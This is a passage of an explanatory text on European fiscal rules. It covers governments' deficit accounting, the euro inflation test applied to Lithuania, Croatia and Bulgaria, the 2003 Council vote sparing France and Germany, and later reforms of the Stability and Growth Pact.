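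They also report that stock-flow adjustments offset most of the part of the deficit caused by recessions, but this finding fits less well with the idea that governments were hiding deficits. Their estimates imply that the adjustments became smaller as recessions enlarged that part of the deficit, whereas a government trying to hide it would have made them larger.

Alves, Mendes and Leal (2026), in *Stock-Flow Adjustments and Fiscal Sustainability in the European Union*, have since shown that this kind of evidence can easily go wrong. If a researcher calculates the stock-flow adjustment with the wrong sign or the wrong measure of the budget balance, the deficit gets mixed into it. In data for 27 countries, one such mistake produced a correlation of −0.77 between the adjustment and the budget balance before interest, while the correct formula gave −0.13. Von Hagen and Wolff used the correct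 formula, so this criticism does not undermine their result. A milder criticism does apply, because any understatement of the deficit, whether accidental or deliberate, makes the stock-flow adjustment too high by the same amount.

In the third study, *It Isn't Just about Greece*, Alt, Lassen and Wehner (2014) examined which governments did it and when, using data from fourteen EU countries from 1990 to 2007. They scored each country on budget transparency, meaning how fully it publishes its plans, risks and audited results, and estimated how elections, slumps and the Pact affected stock-flow adjustments at different levels of transparency. At Greece's level, the lowest, each year closer to an election added about 1% of GDP to the adjustment. At the level of Italy and Portugal it added about 0.5%, and in the most transparent countries elections had no such effect. The Pact added about 4% of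 GDP at Greece's level but had no significant effect at higher levels of transparency.

In the six countries with detailed data, most of the election effect came from the item where governments record share purchases. For example, in 2002, an election year, Eurostat challenged Portugal's treatment of €7.4 billion in subsidies to seven public companies, including the Lisbon metro, and the government refused to provide information. One weakness of the study is that it gives each country a single transparency score for the whole period, so the score may reflect other lasting differences between countries such as Greece and Sweden.

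Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. The popular version is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Before Maastricht, a falling deficit was decent evidence that a government was getting its finances in order. Once entry to the euro depended on the figure, governments had a reason to lower it by other means, so a falling deficit became weaker evidence.

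All three studies find patterns, but these cannot establish why an official recorded a particular payment in a particular way. The motive for some of the 1997 measures is clear without statistics. Italy, for example, named its tax after the currency it wanted to join. The Greek case is less clear. Six of the seven corrections to Greece's 1999 deficit raised it, whereas careless errors should produce a more even mix of increases and decreases. But Eurostat's report mostly describes the earlier data as "incomplete", which leaves open whether anyone falsified them.

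### Stronger powers for Eurostat

In 2004 Eurostat depended on figures that governments compiled themselves. It could visit national statisticians, rule on how to record a transaction and publish its doubts, but it had no legal power to audit. The European Commission (2004) found weaknesses in Greece, in Eurostat's own work and in the reporting system as a whole.

Eurostat soon became more willing to object in public. In March 2005 it declined to validate Italy's figures and announced further corrections to Greece's, some of them for unpaid hospital bills. Later that year the EU allowed Eurostat to make extra visits where it suspected serious problems, but these visits still fell short of audits.

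These changes did not fix the Greek data. In April 2009 Greece forecast a deficit of 3.7% of GDP for that year, but by November 2010 the figure had risen to 15.4%. Part of the gap reflects the recession, but Eurostat also had formal reservations about the data. In 2010 the EU gave Eurostat the right to inspect the accounts of public bodies when it suspected a problem. In 2011 the EU introduced fines of up to 0.2% of GDP for governments that misreport their deficit or debt deliberately or through serious negligence. EU ministers imposed the first such fine in 2015, charging Spain €18.9 million because the Valencia region had failed to report health spending.

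Twice a year, governments must now also reconcile their deficit with the change in their debt, a check that Koen and van den Noord had recommended. The rules have greatly affected even powerful members. Germany's debt rose from 74.4% of GDP in 2009 to 83.2% in 2010, mainly because statisticians counted the bodies that were winding down two failed banks as part of the government.

Audits work best when a government leaves out spending that belongs in the figures, as Greece did. They would not have affected the France Télécom payment, which France reported openly and Eurostat had approved.

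## When was the same test applied strictly?

In May 2006 the European Commission and the European Central Bank (ECB) rejected Lithuania's bid to adopt the euro because its inflation was slightly too high. According to the Commission's *Convergence Report 2006 on Lithuania* (2006), inflation had averaged 2.7% over the year to March, and the limit was 2.6%. Lithuania's public finances met the requirements, with a deficit of 0.5% of GDP in 2005 and debt below 19%.

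Agence Europe's *Commission suggests Slovenia should adopt euro in 2007* (2006) reported that the two institutions approved Slovenia, which met all four tests, on the same day. Lithuania's bid to join in 2007 failed because the Commission did not propose it, and the country joined in 2015.

### How the inflation limit is worked out

The limit lies 1.5 percentage points above the inflation of "at most, the three best performing Member States", which the Commission takes to mean the average of the three lowest rates in the EU. Inflation here means the rise in a country's average price index over twelve months, compared with the twelve months before. For March 2006, Albers, Plecity and Zakova (2006), in *2006 Convergence Report on Lithuania*, the Commission's technical annex, used Sweden (0.9%), Finland (1.0%) and Poland (1.5%):

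limit = (0.9 + 1.0 + 1.5) / 3 + 1.5 = 2.63

Lithuania's prime minister, Algirdas Brazauskas, asked the Commission to round 2.63% up to 2.7%, according to *Lithuania – kept out of euro on a technicality* (Leonard, 2006). This was a weak argument, since 2.63 is nearer to 2.6. He also objected that Sweden and Poland did not use the euro, which was a better point.

In *Europe must relax its inflation test for euro entrants*, the London economists Buiter and Sibert (2006) questioned what "best performing" meant. The ECB aimed for inflation just below 2%, so by that standard Sweden's 0.9% was too low. They suggested using a target of about 1.8% as the benchmark, and thought the euro-area average made more economic sense than a comparison with the whole EU. The table shows what these and other choices would have meant.

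| Benchmark | Limit in March 2006 | Lithuania, at 2.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden alone | 2.4% | Fails |
| Sweden, Finland and Poland (official) | 2.6% | Fails |
| The three lowest in the EU apart from Sweden | At least 2.8% | Passes |
| The three lowest in the euro area | At least 2.8% | Passes |
| The ECB's target, taken as 1.8% | 3.3% | Passes |
| The euro-area average of 2.3% | 3.8% | Passes |

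The two minimums follow from Poland having the third-lowest inflation. Every country except Sweden and Finland had inflation of at least 1.5%, so the limit was at least (1.0 + 1.5 + 1.5) / 3 + 1.5, or about 2.8%.

The treaty refers to "Member States", which counts against a benchmark of only euro countries. But it specifies "at most" three, so using Sweden alone would have been permissible.

The result also depended on which month's figures were used. Agence Europe reported in *Vilnius said to be respecting inflation criterion* (2006) that, two days after the refusal, Lithuania announced that it met the test on the April figures, which had raised the limit to 2.7%.

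The ECB and the Commission told their critics that they had used the same benchmark in all five earlier reports. In *Lithuania exclusion from eurozone violates spirit of the entry treaty*, Buiter and Sibert (2006) compared this to a taxpayer who is caught after five years of false returns and defends himself by saying he has always filed that way. The comparison is a little unfair, because a false return is always wrong, whereas the treaty let the Commission choose a benchmark. Keeping to a choice made before anyone knew which countries it would exclude also has some value.

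### Which countries count as outliers?

The method was less settled than that defence implied. In 2004 the Commission had already left Lithuania out of the calculation because its inflation was negative and far below the other countries' rates.

The European Commission's *Convergence Report 2022* (2022) lists the other outliers up to then as Ireland in 2010; Greece in 2013; Greece, Bulgaria and Cyprus in 2014; and Cyprus and Romania in 2016. A country 1.5 points below the euro-area average has generally counted as an outlier, but Cyprus in 2014 and Romania in 2016 counted at only 1.4 points below.

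Sweden was also 1.4 points below the average in 2006. The outlier rule would still have required a cause specific to Sweden. In *Discretion lets Croatia in the euro area in 2023*, Darvas (2022) suggests energy prices, which had risen by 6.9% in Sweden, compared with 11.2% in the euro area. Darvas would also have excluded Poland, partly because its currency had risen sharply, but that is harder to justify because Polish inflation was only 0.8 points below the average. Excluding Sweden alone would have been enough to let Lithuania in.

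The ECB promises in its *Convergence Report, June 2025* to apply the criteria "in a strict manner", but says it does not identify outliers mechanically. These statements can both be true, but an applicant near the limit cannot know in advance what the limit will be.

### Croatia in 2022 and Bulgaria in 2025

In 2022 the outlier rule decided whether Croatia, with inflation of 4.7%, could join the euro. The three lowest rates in the EU were Malta's 2.1%, Portugal's 2.6% and France's 3.2%, which would have given a limit of 4.1%. The Commission and the ECB left out Malta and Portugal as outliers and used France, Finland (3.3%) and Greece (3.6%) instead. This raised the limit to 4.9%, and Croatia adopted the euro in January 2023. Both exclusions were necessary, because leaving out only Malta would have given a limit of 4.5%, and leaving out only Portugal would have given 4.4%.

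The European Commission had reasons for treating both Malta and Portugal as outliers. Malta's government had kept energy prices stable while they soared elsewhere. Portugal had held down gas and electricity prices, and its tourism, which depends on air travel, was recovering slowly from the pandemic. Their inflation was 2.3 and 1.8 percentage points below the average, further than that of some earlier outliers, so the Commission was not inventing a rule to help Croatia.

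Darvas objects that the reasons for excluding Malta and Portugal also applied to other countries. Energy prices had risen slightly less in Croatia than in Portugal, and Greece, which stayed in the benchmark, had a weaker economy than Portugal. Other defensible adjustments would have admitted both Croatia and Bulgaria, or neither. A month later, on the May figures, Croatia's inflation was 5.4% and the limit, with Malta and Portugal still excluded, was 5.3%, so Croatia would have failed by a tenth of a percentage point, the same margin as Lithuania.

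Bulgaria failed the test in 2022, with inflation of 5.9%. It failed again in 2024, although the Commission's exclusions that year raised the limit by a percentage point. According to *Bulgaria maintains price stability in line with eurozone criteria*, from the Bulgarian news agency BTA, the country first met the test in February 2025, and its government requested an assessment that month. The European Commission's *Convergence Report 2025 on Bulgaria* (2025) calculated a limit of 2.8% from the inflation rates of Ireland (1.2%), Finland (1.3%) and Italy (1.4%), and excluded no country as an outlier.

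Bulgaria passed with inflation of 2.7%, the same rate that had kept Lithuania out, and did not need a lenient interpretation of the rule. It had also timed its request well, whereas Lithuania had applied in March 2006 after almost a year above the limit.

### Does political weight explain the difference?

Lithuania was refused entry to the euro for missing the inflation limit by 0.1 percentage points, although Belgium and Italy had been admitted with debts about twice the debt limit. The table compares these cases with the later ones. Its entries for political weight and the consequences of refusal are judgements.

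| Applicant | Size of the excess | Wording of the criterion | Political weight | Cost of refusal to those deciding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, 1998 | Debt 62.2 points over 60% of GDP | Exception for debt falling at a "satisfactory pace" | Medium: a founding EU member | High: a split among the Benelux countries at the launch | Admitted |
| Italy, 1998 | Debt 61.6 points over 60% of GDP | The same | High: a founding member with a large economy | High: a major competitor free to devalue | Admitted |
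| Lithuania, 2006 | Inflation 0.1 points over | Fixed margin, undefined "best performing" countries | Low: small, in the EU since 2004 | Low: the euro was well established | Refused |
| Croatia, 2022 | None officially; 0.6 points over without the exclusions | The same as for Lithuania | Low: small, in the EU since 2013 | Low | Admitted |
| Bulgaria, 2025 | None: 0.1 points under | The same as for Lithuania | Low: small, in the EU since 2007 | Low | Admitted |

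Kropienė, Kropas and Dulkys, in *The Problem of Asymmetry in Euro Area Enlargement*, argue that power explains the refusal. In 1998 the candidates judged one another, and a minister whose own country needed leniency had good reason to show it to Italy. By 2006 the ministers of the euro countries met separately before the full Council did, and they needed nothing from Lithuania.

Kropienė and colleagues also point out that in January 2006, before Lithuania had applied, Austria's finance minister predicted that only Slovenia would join in 2007. The decision may already have been made, but Lithuania had been above the limit since the previous April, so the prediction was not difficult to make.

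Croatia is the main problem for this theory. It joined even though it had no more influence than Lithuania and refusing it would have done the euro countries little harm. The Commission found no applicant ready in 2020 or 2024. Greece joined in 2001 with debt of about 100% of GDP, so leniency on debt was not limited to powerful countries.

Lithuania itself benefited from a generous reading of the exchange-rate rule in 2006. It had been in the exchange-rate mechanism for 22 months instead of the required 24, but the European Commission passed it on this point, noting that it would complete the two years before ministers could decide in July.

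### Wording, experience and forecasts

The difference in wording between the debt and inflation tests explains much of this. To admit Belgium and Italy, ministers only had to find that debt was falling at a "satisfactory pace". The inflation test has no such clause, so the Commission could have admitted Lithuania only by openly changing the benchmark, at a time when several other new EU members were preparing to apply. Small countries have used the debt exception too. Croatia's debt was above 60% of GDP in 2021, but it was falling at the rate the EU had by then added to the rules. Wording does not explain the Commission's treatment of Croatia's inflation, though, because in that case it did change the benchmark.

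The assessors may also have learned from experience. Leonard described a "distinct disinclination to bend the rules" in 2006, after Greece had entered on inaccurate figures, and noted serious doubts about the earlier decision to admit Italy and Portugal. Taylor (2006) reported in *Commission snubs Lithuania's euro bid* that national governments also wanted a very strict interpretation. But experience cannot fully explain the strictness, because the same assessors were flexible about Lithuania's 22 months.

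The two decisions on Lithuania are easier to reconcile if the Commission was considering how each number would change. The months in the exchange-rate mechanism could only increase, while the Commission expected inflation to average 3.5% in 2006. Looking ahead had a basis in the treaty, since the protocol quoted by the European Central Bank requires "a price performance that is sustainable" as well as a rate within the limit. The protocol does not define how long inflation must stay low, as Lithuania's finance minister complained in The Baltic Times' *Almunia's stance on Lithuania's euro membership irks Balcytis*.

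Forecasts were an unreliable basis for distinguishing the two countries. Croatia's inflation was also expected to rise, but the Commission thought the limit would rise too, reaching 6.3% by December 2022. It expected Lithuania to stay above its limit and Croatia to stay below. The next month's figures showed the opposite, with Lithuania within its limit and Croatia over. One year's inflation was also a poor guide to later years. Darvas notes that all of the first eleven members met the inflation test in 1997 and 1998, but six would have failed it in 2000.

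No large country has applied with inflation just over the limit, so nobody knows whether the Commission would have refused Italy at 2.7%. The lenient decisions of 1998 involved other criteria and were made when leaders could no longer postpone the euro's launch. Five cases are too few to separate the effects of wording, power and timing, but they do show that small countries don't always get the strict reading. The most likely explanation for Lithuania's rejection is that the wording and the forecast both supported it, and the people deciding had little to lose by refusing.

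## What happened when France and Germany broke the deficit limit in 2003?

On 25 November 2003, EU finance ministers refused to take the next step in the excessive deficit procedure against France and Germany. Nobody disputed that both countries had deficits above 3% of GDP, and the ministers had ruled earlier that year that these deficits were excessive. Unlike Lithuania in 2006, the two countries were already in the euro, and each could vote on the other's case.

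### The steps from a report to a fine

The treaty set the order of the steps, and the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1467/97* (1997), part of the Stability and Growth Pact, added deadlines and a scale of penalties.

| Step | Who acts | Who votes in the Council | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Report on the country's finances | Commission | No vote | None |
| 2. Opinion that the deficit is excessive | Commission | No vote | None |
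| 3. Decision that an excessive deficit exists | Council | All EU countries, including the one concerned | Three months after the date for reporting figures |
| 4. Recommendation to correct it | Council | All EU countries except the one concerned | Together with step 3; the country then has up to four months to act |
| 5. Finding that the country has not acted effectively | Council | As in step 4 | Immediately after the country's deadline |
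| 6. Formal notice to cut the deficit | Council | Euro countries except the one concerned | One month after step 5 |
| 7. Penalties, normally a deposit that earns no interest | Council | As in step 6 | Two months after step 6 |
| 8. Conversion of the deposit into a fine | Council | As in step 6 | Two years after step 7 |

Step 3 needed a qualified majority, and every later step needed two-thirds of the weighted votes. The Council could act only on a recommendation from the Commission. If a motion failed, the procedure stopped at that step until somebody tried again.

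The regulation set the first deposit as a percentage of GDP, up to a maximum of 0.5%:

deposit = 0.2 + (deficit − 3) / 10

France ran a deficit of 4.2% of GDP in 2003, so its deposit would have been 0.32% of GDP, or roughly €5 billion. At first France would have lost only the interest on the deposit. Any fine would have gone to the euro countries that had no excessive deficit, so their ministers had a financial reason to be strict.

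The rules had one exception for a government in a slump. The Commission would normally treat a deficit above 3% as exceptional if GDP had fallen by at least 2% in a year, and the Council could accept a smaller fall if it was unusually abrupt or costly. In autumn 2003 the Commission expected growth of zero in Germany and 0.1% in France, so neither country was forecast to have the fall in GDP that the exception required.

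### Portugal went first

The table shows the three countries' deficits as a percentage of GDP. Portugal's figures for 2001 to 2003 are Commission data from EU Monitor, and the rest are figures governments had reported to Eurostat by March 2005.

| Country | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.8 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| France | 1.5 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Portugal | 4.4 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.9 |

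Portugal was the first euro country to go through the excessive deficit procedure. In July 2002 it confirmed a deficit of 4.1% for 2001, which it later revised to 4.4%. According to the European Commission's *Abrogation of the decision on the existence of an excessive deficit* (2004), the Commission issued its report in September, and the Council found the deficit excessive on 5 November. Agence Europe's *Portugal has to bring its deficit down to less than 3%* (2002) reported that the government had until the end of the year to bring the deficit below the limit.

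By then Portugal had passed an emergency budget, which became law in June 2002 with measures worth about 0.6% of GDP (European Commission, 2003). The government raised the main rate of value-added tax from 17% to 19% and cut investment. It also relied on one-off measures, such as selling unpaid tax claims to a bank in 2003. The deficit stayed below 3%, and the Council closed the case in May 2004.

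### The cases against Germany and France

On 21 January 2003 the Council found Germany's deficit excessive and gave the government until 21 May to adopt measures that would cut it to 2.75% that year. France's deficit for 2002 was then estimated at 2.8%, so France received only an early warning, a preliminary step for countries approaching the limit. According to Agence Europe's *Launch of procedures against France ad Germany on public deficits* (2003), Germany accepted its treatment, but the French finance minister, Francis Mer, abstained on the recommendations to France. He objected to a timetable for balancing the budget by 2006 and compared France to a cyclist who climbs more slowly than the others but still means to reach the summit. Mer also complained that some countries had broken their promises the year before. Agence Europe took this as a reference to Germany and Portugal, which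 had escaped an early warning in early 2002.

The French deficit for 2002 turned out to be above 3%. On 3 June the Council found it excessive, gave France until 3 October to take measures and told it to correct the deficit by 2004. President Jacques Chirac responded in July by calling for "a more political interpretation" of the rules (Davies, 2003).

Germany met its first deadline. In May the Commission accepted that the government had announced measures worth about 1% of GDP, and the procedure paused. On 8 October the Commission concluded that France had missed its own deadline without taking effective action, and on 21 October it recommended a formal notice (step 6). The notice would give France until 2005, a year longer than before, to bring its deficit within the limit. It would also require France to cut its cyclically adjusted deficit by 1% of GDP in 2004. This measure estimates what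 the deficit would be if the economy were performing normally.

The Council was due to consider France on 4 November. The evening before, the euro countries' ministers agreed to wait until 25 November. Agence Europe's *Postponement until 25 November of decision on French excessive deficit* (2003) reported that only the Netherlands, Austria and Finland objected, and that a promise from Mer to reduce the adjusted deficit helped persuade the others. Gordon Brown, Britain's finance minister, told parliament that France had committed itself to a deficit below 3% in 2005 (Hansard, 2003).

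The delay brought the two cases together. On 18 November the Commission decided that Germany's measures were inadequate after all and recommended a notice to Germany as well, with the same 2005 deadline and a cut of 0.8% of GDP in 2004.

### The vote of 25 November

The euro countries' ministers argued through the night and had settled on a political alternative by early morning. They even disagreed about whether to vote on the Commission's recommendations. *The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact* (Dutzler and Hable, 2005) reports that holding the vote required a request from the Commission, backed by a majority of countries.

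The Council of the European Union's *2546. samling i Rådet* (2003), the Danish version of the official record, lists the countries that supported each motion. The totals below are calculated from the voting weights then in force, which gave ten votes each to Germany, France, Italy and Britain, eight to Spain, and between two and five to each other member state. The results were the same for France as for Germany.

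| Motion | Votes available | Votes needed | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding of no effective action (step 5) | 77 | 52 | 37 |
| Formal notice (step 6) | 60 | 40 | 30 |
| Political conclusions instead of a notice | 60 | 40 | 40 |

Belgium, Denmark, Greece, Spain, the Netherlands, Austria, Finland and Sweden supported the finding. The six of them that used the euro also supported the notice. After both motions failed, Belgium and Greece joined Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg and Portugal in voting for the conclusions. Germany also voted for them in the French case, as did France in the German case. Spain, the Netherlands, Austria and Finland did not support the conclusions.

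The conclusions passed with no votes to spare, so even Luxembourg, with two votes, could have blocked them. If Germany had voted for the notice to France, the notice would have had exactly the 40 votes it needed, and France's vote would have done the same for the notice to Germany. The finding in step 5 would still have failed, with 47 of the 52 votes it needed. Since the Commission held that a notice required that finding, France and Germany could not have blocked the procedure without help from others.

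In substance, the conclusions were close to what the Commission had asked for. Both countries still had until 2005 to correct their deficits. The required cut for 2004 was 0.8% of GDP for France instead of 1%, and 0.6% for Germany instead of 0.8%. The main change was that the demands no longer came in a formal notice, the last step before penalties.

### What did "abeyance" mean?

The ministers agreed to hold both procedures "in abeyance", pausing them without closing them. They said they were ready to issue the notices if either country broke its commitments.

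The regulation provided for a pause only while a country was complying with the Council's recommendations or with a notice. A pause also suspended the deadline for penalties, which were supposed to follow within ten months of the date for reporting figures. For France, that period would have run out at the end of December. According to a cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*, a Council official told American diplomats that the ministers had used the word to keep penalties possible after that date. The diplomats doubted that the threat was worth much, commenting "once bitten, twice shy", because the Commission had just lost a vote and would have to make another recommendation first.

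The Commission protested in the minutes that the Council had rejected its recommendations without adequately explaining why. The leaders had asked for such explanations at Amsterdam in 1997. The Commission also said the Council's earlier recommendations to the two countries remained in force.

In its *Statement of the Governing Council on the ECOFIN Council conclusions*, issued the same day, the European Central Bank said that it "deeply" regretted the decision and that the decision carried "serious dangers" for the credibility of the rules and for confidence in public finances. It urged France and Germany to keep their promises. The bank had already thought that the Commission's proposals, with the extra year, stretched the rules to their limit.

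### What the Court annulled and what it left alone

In January 2004 the Commission asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul both the Council's failure to adopt the Commission's recommendations and the conclusions the Council adopted instead. On 13 July, in *Commission v Council* (2004), case C-27/04, the Court ruled partly for each side.

The Court annulled the central parts of the conclusions for two reasons. First, the ministers had made the pause depend on promises from France and Germany rather than on compliance with the Council's recommendations, as the regulation required. Second, they had in effect rewritten those recommendations by moving the deadline to 2005. That required a proposal from the Commission and a vote by all the other EU countries, not just those in the euro.

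The Court held that the failed votes left nothing to annul, because the Council had taken no decision without a two-thirds majority. No rule treated a missed deadline as a decision, and the Council could still act after the deadline had passed. The Court accepted that a procedure may stall in practice because ministers cannot reach a majority. It also confirmed that ministers may change the measures the Commission recommends if enough of them agree.

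The Court expressly left open whether the Council could be obliged to issue a notice to a country that kept ignoring its recommendations. Under the treaty, the Council "may" issue one. The regulation's wording was stricter, but the Council argued that a regulation could not override the treaty. The Court pointed out that the Commission could sue the Council for failing to act. Dutzler and Hable think it uncertain whether such a case would succeed, partly because the Council had held a vote.

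If the ministers had simply rejected the recommendations and done nothing more, the procedures would have been just as stuck, and the Commission would have had no conclusions to challenge. The Council had argued that saying nothing would have damaged the Pact and unsettled the markets. The Court struck down the part of the decision in which the ministers had asked for something in return. The judgment had some formal effect, because it restored the earlier recommendations, including the 2004 deadline for France.

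Barthelemy (2004), in *Court Annuls EU Ministers' Deficit Decision*, reported that the Commission's president, Romano Prodi, saw the ruling as confirming the role of the Pact, while Germany welcomed the flexibility it allowed. King (2004), in *Commission go-slow over budget deficits*, reported the next day that the Commission would make no new recommendations on France and Germany until the autumn.

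### Did the large countries exempt themselves?

According to The Independent's *France and Germany escape fines for breaking euro rules*, Paris and Berlin had persuaded the other ministers to let them off. Theo Waigel, who had been one of the Pact's main advocates as Germany's finance minister, was "outraged" that his own country should disregard it. The voting figures partly support the newspaper's account, since France and Germany each supplied a quarter of the votes that spared the other.

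But France and Germany also needed the votes of Italy and five smaller countries. Dutzler and Hable attribute the result to mutual support between the accused countries and others that expected to break the limit. Portugal, whose own deficit procedure was still open, voted for leniency.

Giulio Tremonti, the Italian minister who chaired the meeting, defended the decision as "perfectly in line with the letter and the spirit" of the treaty and the Pact (RFE/RL, 2003). He saw the dispute as procedural, because both countries were willing to comply, though more slowly than the Commission wanted. Gerhard Schröder, the German chancellor, called the decision a sensible compromise between cutting the deficit and supporting the first signs of growth.

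The economic case for more time was good. Between spring and autumn, the Commission had lowered its 2003 and 2004 growth forecasts for France by a total of 1.6 percentage points. A common rule of thumb is that each point of lost output adds about half a point to the deficit, so the slowdown alone could have added 0.8 points. The case was weaker for Germany. The Council put Germany's lost growth at almost two points, but the forecasts quoted in its conclusions had fallen by only 0.8. Even so, the Commission agreed that cutting too much in a single year could harm the economy, and it had offered both countries an extra year for that reason.

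That offer also weakens the ministers' defence, because the notices already took the slump into account. Ministers who thought the cuts for 2004 were too severe could have reduced them by 0.2% of GDP and still issued the notices. The slump justified milder targets but does not explain why the ministers removed the targets' legal force. Dutzler and Hable conclude that the ministers were mainly trying to avoid the last step before penalties, and the small difference between the two sets of targets supports that conclusion.

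The Council took the same two formal steps, a decision and a recommendation, against Portugal as against Germany and France. By the end of 2003 it had not issued a notice to any of them, although Portugal is often cited as the small country that had to obey the rules. The measures Germany announced for 2003 were also worth more, relative to GDP, than Portugal's emergency budget of 2002. Portugal's case ended differently because its reported deficit fell below 3%, so ministers never had to decide whether to go further. Nobody knows whether they would have issued a notice if Portugal had refused to raise taxes.

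The Portuguese had better grounds to complain about the timing. They had raised taxes before the procedure began, and the Council gave them less than two months to get below the limit. A year later the ministers gave France and Germany, both richer countries, more time and did not issue them a notice. The strictness did not lastingly reduce Portugal's deficit, which was back up at 6.1% of GDP in 2005, according to the European Commission.

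France and Germany had promised to get below 3% in 2005. France reported a deficit of 2.9% that year and Germany 3.3%. The Council issued its first notice in February 2005, to Greece, and Germany did not receive one until March 2006. The cases were not equivalent, because Greece had a larger deficit and a record of inaccurate figures, but Greece also had only five Council votes under the 2003 weights, half as many as France or Germany.

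## What became of the deficit limit after 2003?

In March 2005, sixteen months after finance ministers had paused the procedures against France and Germany, EU leaders agreed to rewrite the Stability and Growth Pact. They did not change the 3% limit, and neither did any later reform. The limit is set in a protocol to the treaty, and replacing it would need the agreement of every government. Most of the other rules, including what excuses a deficit, how fast debt must fall and how ministers vote on a fine, are in ordinary laws, which the EU has changed a great deal.

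| Period | Main change | What moved |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | A list of factors that can excuse a deficit, a wider definition of a slump, longer deadlines | Method of judging a breach; timing of the consequence |
| 2011 | Fines that take effect unless ministers vote them down; a required pace for reducing debt | Decider; consequence; a new number for debt |
| 2020–2023 | General escape clause | Consequence, for all countries at once |
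| 2024 | A spending limit for each country, slower debt reduction, smaller fines | Method; number for debt; consequence |
| 2025–2028 | National escape clauses for defence and, from 2026, energy | In effect the number, for countries that use them |

### A longer list of excuses

The 2005 reform listed what could count among the treaty's "other relevant factors", including a country's growth prospects, its spending on research and public investment, and the cost of pension reforms. Governments could also point to money spent on the unification of Europe, which allowed Germany to cite the cost of rebuilding its formerly communist east, and to anything else they thought relevant. These factors counted towards the verdict only if the deficit was still close to 3% and the excess was temporary.

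A second change would have been more useful to Germany in 2003. Previously, a fall in GDP normally had to be at least 2% to count as exceptional. Now any fall could count, and so could a long period of growth well below the economy's normal rate. Germany's economy was stagnating, so it would have had a reasonable claim to the exception, although ministers would still have had to accept that its 3.8% deficit was close to 3%.

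The reform also gave governments more time. The maximum period between the date for reporting figures and the first penalties rose from ten months to sixteen. If the economy worsened unexpectedly, the Council could repeat a recommendation with a later deadline, as long as the Commission proposed it. This gave ministers a lawful way to postpone a deadline, as they had tried to do for France in 2003.

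Much of this was sensible. A 2% fall in GDP is rare, and cutting government spending while the economy stagnates can weaken it further. But France and Germany had both been over the limit for three years when they helped negotiate the new wording, and most of the changes would have benefited them.

### Fines that ministers could not easily block

The next reform tightened the Pact. In 2010 Greece needed emergency loans from the other euro countries, and governments concluded that the Pact had been too weak. In 2011 the EU adopted six laws, known as the six-pack, which introduced reverse majority voting for penalties. Under this rule, a fine that the Commission recommends takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers votes against it within ten days.

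In 2003, the motion to send France a formal notice won 30 of the 60 weighted votes and failed because it needed 40. Under a reverse majority, its opponents would have needed 40 votes to stop it, and they had at most 30.

The new rule applied only to deposits and fines, however. A finding that a country had taken no effective action still needed an ordinary majority, because the treaty required one. Governments tried to close this gap with a separate agreement, the Fiscal Compact of 2012, in which the euro countries promised to support the Commission's recommendations on deficits unless a qualified majority of them disagreed.

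The Compact also required each country to set up a domestic mechanism to correct its budget automatically when it strayed. Larch, Jankovics and Busse, in *Enforcement of EU Fiscal Rules*, found that countries with a better-designed mechanism and a more efficient government complied better. They add that the Compact "de facto ceased to exist" with the reform of 2024.

Penalties could also come earlier. The Council could now fine a euro country 0.2% of GDP as soon as it found that the country had not acted on a recommendation. Previously, the country would first have received a notice and then paid a deposit.

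### Why Spain and Portugal paid nothing

Ministers reached that point for the first time in July 2016. Spain was supposed to cut its 2015 deficit to 4.2% of GDP but ran one of about 5%. Portugal was supposed to get below 3% but ran a deficit of 4.4%. On 12 July the Council found that neither country had taken effective action, a finding it had failed to make against France and Germany. The Commission then had twenty days to recommend a fine. A fine of 0.2% of GDP would have been about €2 billion for Spain and about €360 million for Portugal.

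The law also allowed the Commission to reduce or cancel a fine in exceptional economic circumstances or after a reasoned request from the country. Both governments made such requests, citing their recessions and the reforms they had carried out. On 27 July the Commission recommended setting the fines at zero, and in August the ministers did not reject the recommendation.

Reverse majority voting applied to that recommendation too. The EU had designed the rule to stop a few governments from saving a country from a fine. But once the Commission recommended a fine of zero, ministers who wanted a real fine needed a qualified majority to overturn the recommendation, which left the decision almost entirely to the Commission.

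There is little sign that most ministers minded. Newspapers reported that Wolfgang Schäuble, Germany's finance minister and usually an advocate of strict rules, had telephoned commissioners to argue against a fine. The timing was also poor for fining Spain or Portugal, because Britain had voted a month earlier to leave the EU and Spain had just held its second election in six months without producing a government.

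The Commission had been lenient before, most visibly towards France. When the Council opened a procedure against France in 2009, it gave the country until 2012 to bring its deficit within the limit. On the Commission's recommendation, it then moved the deadline to 2013, 2015 and 2017. In May 2016 a French television interviewer asked Jean-Claude Juncker, by then president of the Commission, why France kept getting more leeway. He answered, "because it is France", and added that nobody should apply the rules blindly.

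The remark is often quoted as proof that large countries get special treatment, and it is hard to dismiss because it came from the person in charge. But two months later the Commission also spared Portugal, which has about a sixth of France's population. The reform may explain all three cases better, because it made being strict riskier for the Commission. In 2003 the Commission could recommend tough measures knowing that ministers might refuse them and take the blame. After 2011, a fine it recommended would almost certainly go through, and it would have to answer for the result.

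Defenders of the decision can point out that both deficits fell anyway. Portugal's was about 2% in 2016, and the Council closed its case the next year. Spain left the procedure in 2019.

Ministers came closest to punishing a country for its deficit in March 2012, when they voted to suspend €495 million of EU funds for Hungary from January 2013. They lifted the suspension in June 2012, after Hungary announced budget measures. Hungary is outside the euro, so it could lose funds but could not be fined under the procedure.

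### A required pace for reducing debt

The 2011 laws also put a number on the "satisfactory pace" at which debt above 60% of GDP had to fall. A country had to close an average of one-twentieth of the gap each year, measured over three years. For a single year, that is:

required fall in debt = (debt − 60) / 20

Belgium would have met this rule in 1997 and Italy would not, though ministers admitted both. Belgium began that year with a debt of 126.9% of GDP, which needed to fall by 3.3 points and fell by 4.7. Italy's debt began at 124.0% and needed to fall by 3.2 points, but fell by only 2.4.

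This seemingly strict rule would have been easy to meet for a country that grew by 5% a year, as negotiators had assumed at Maastricht. If debt is 120% of GDP, it must fall by three percentage points. Growth of 5% alone lowers it to 114.3% of GDP, so the government can run a deficit of 2.7% and still end the year at 117%. With 3% growth, the deficit can be no more than 0.5%, and with 2% growth the government needs a surplus.

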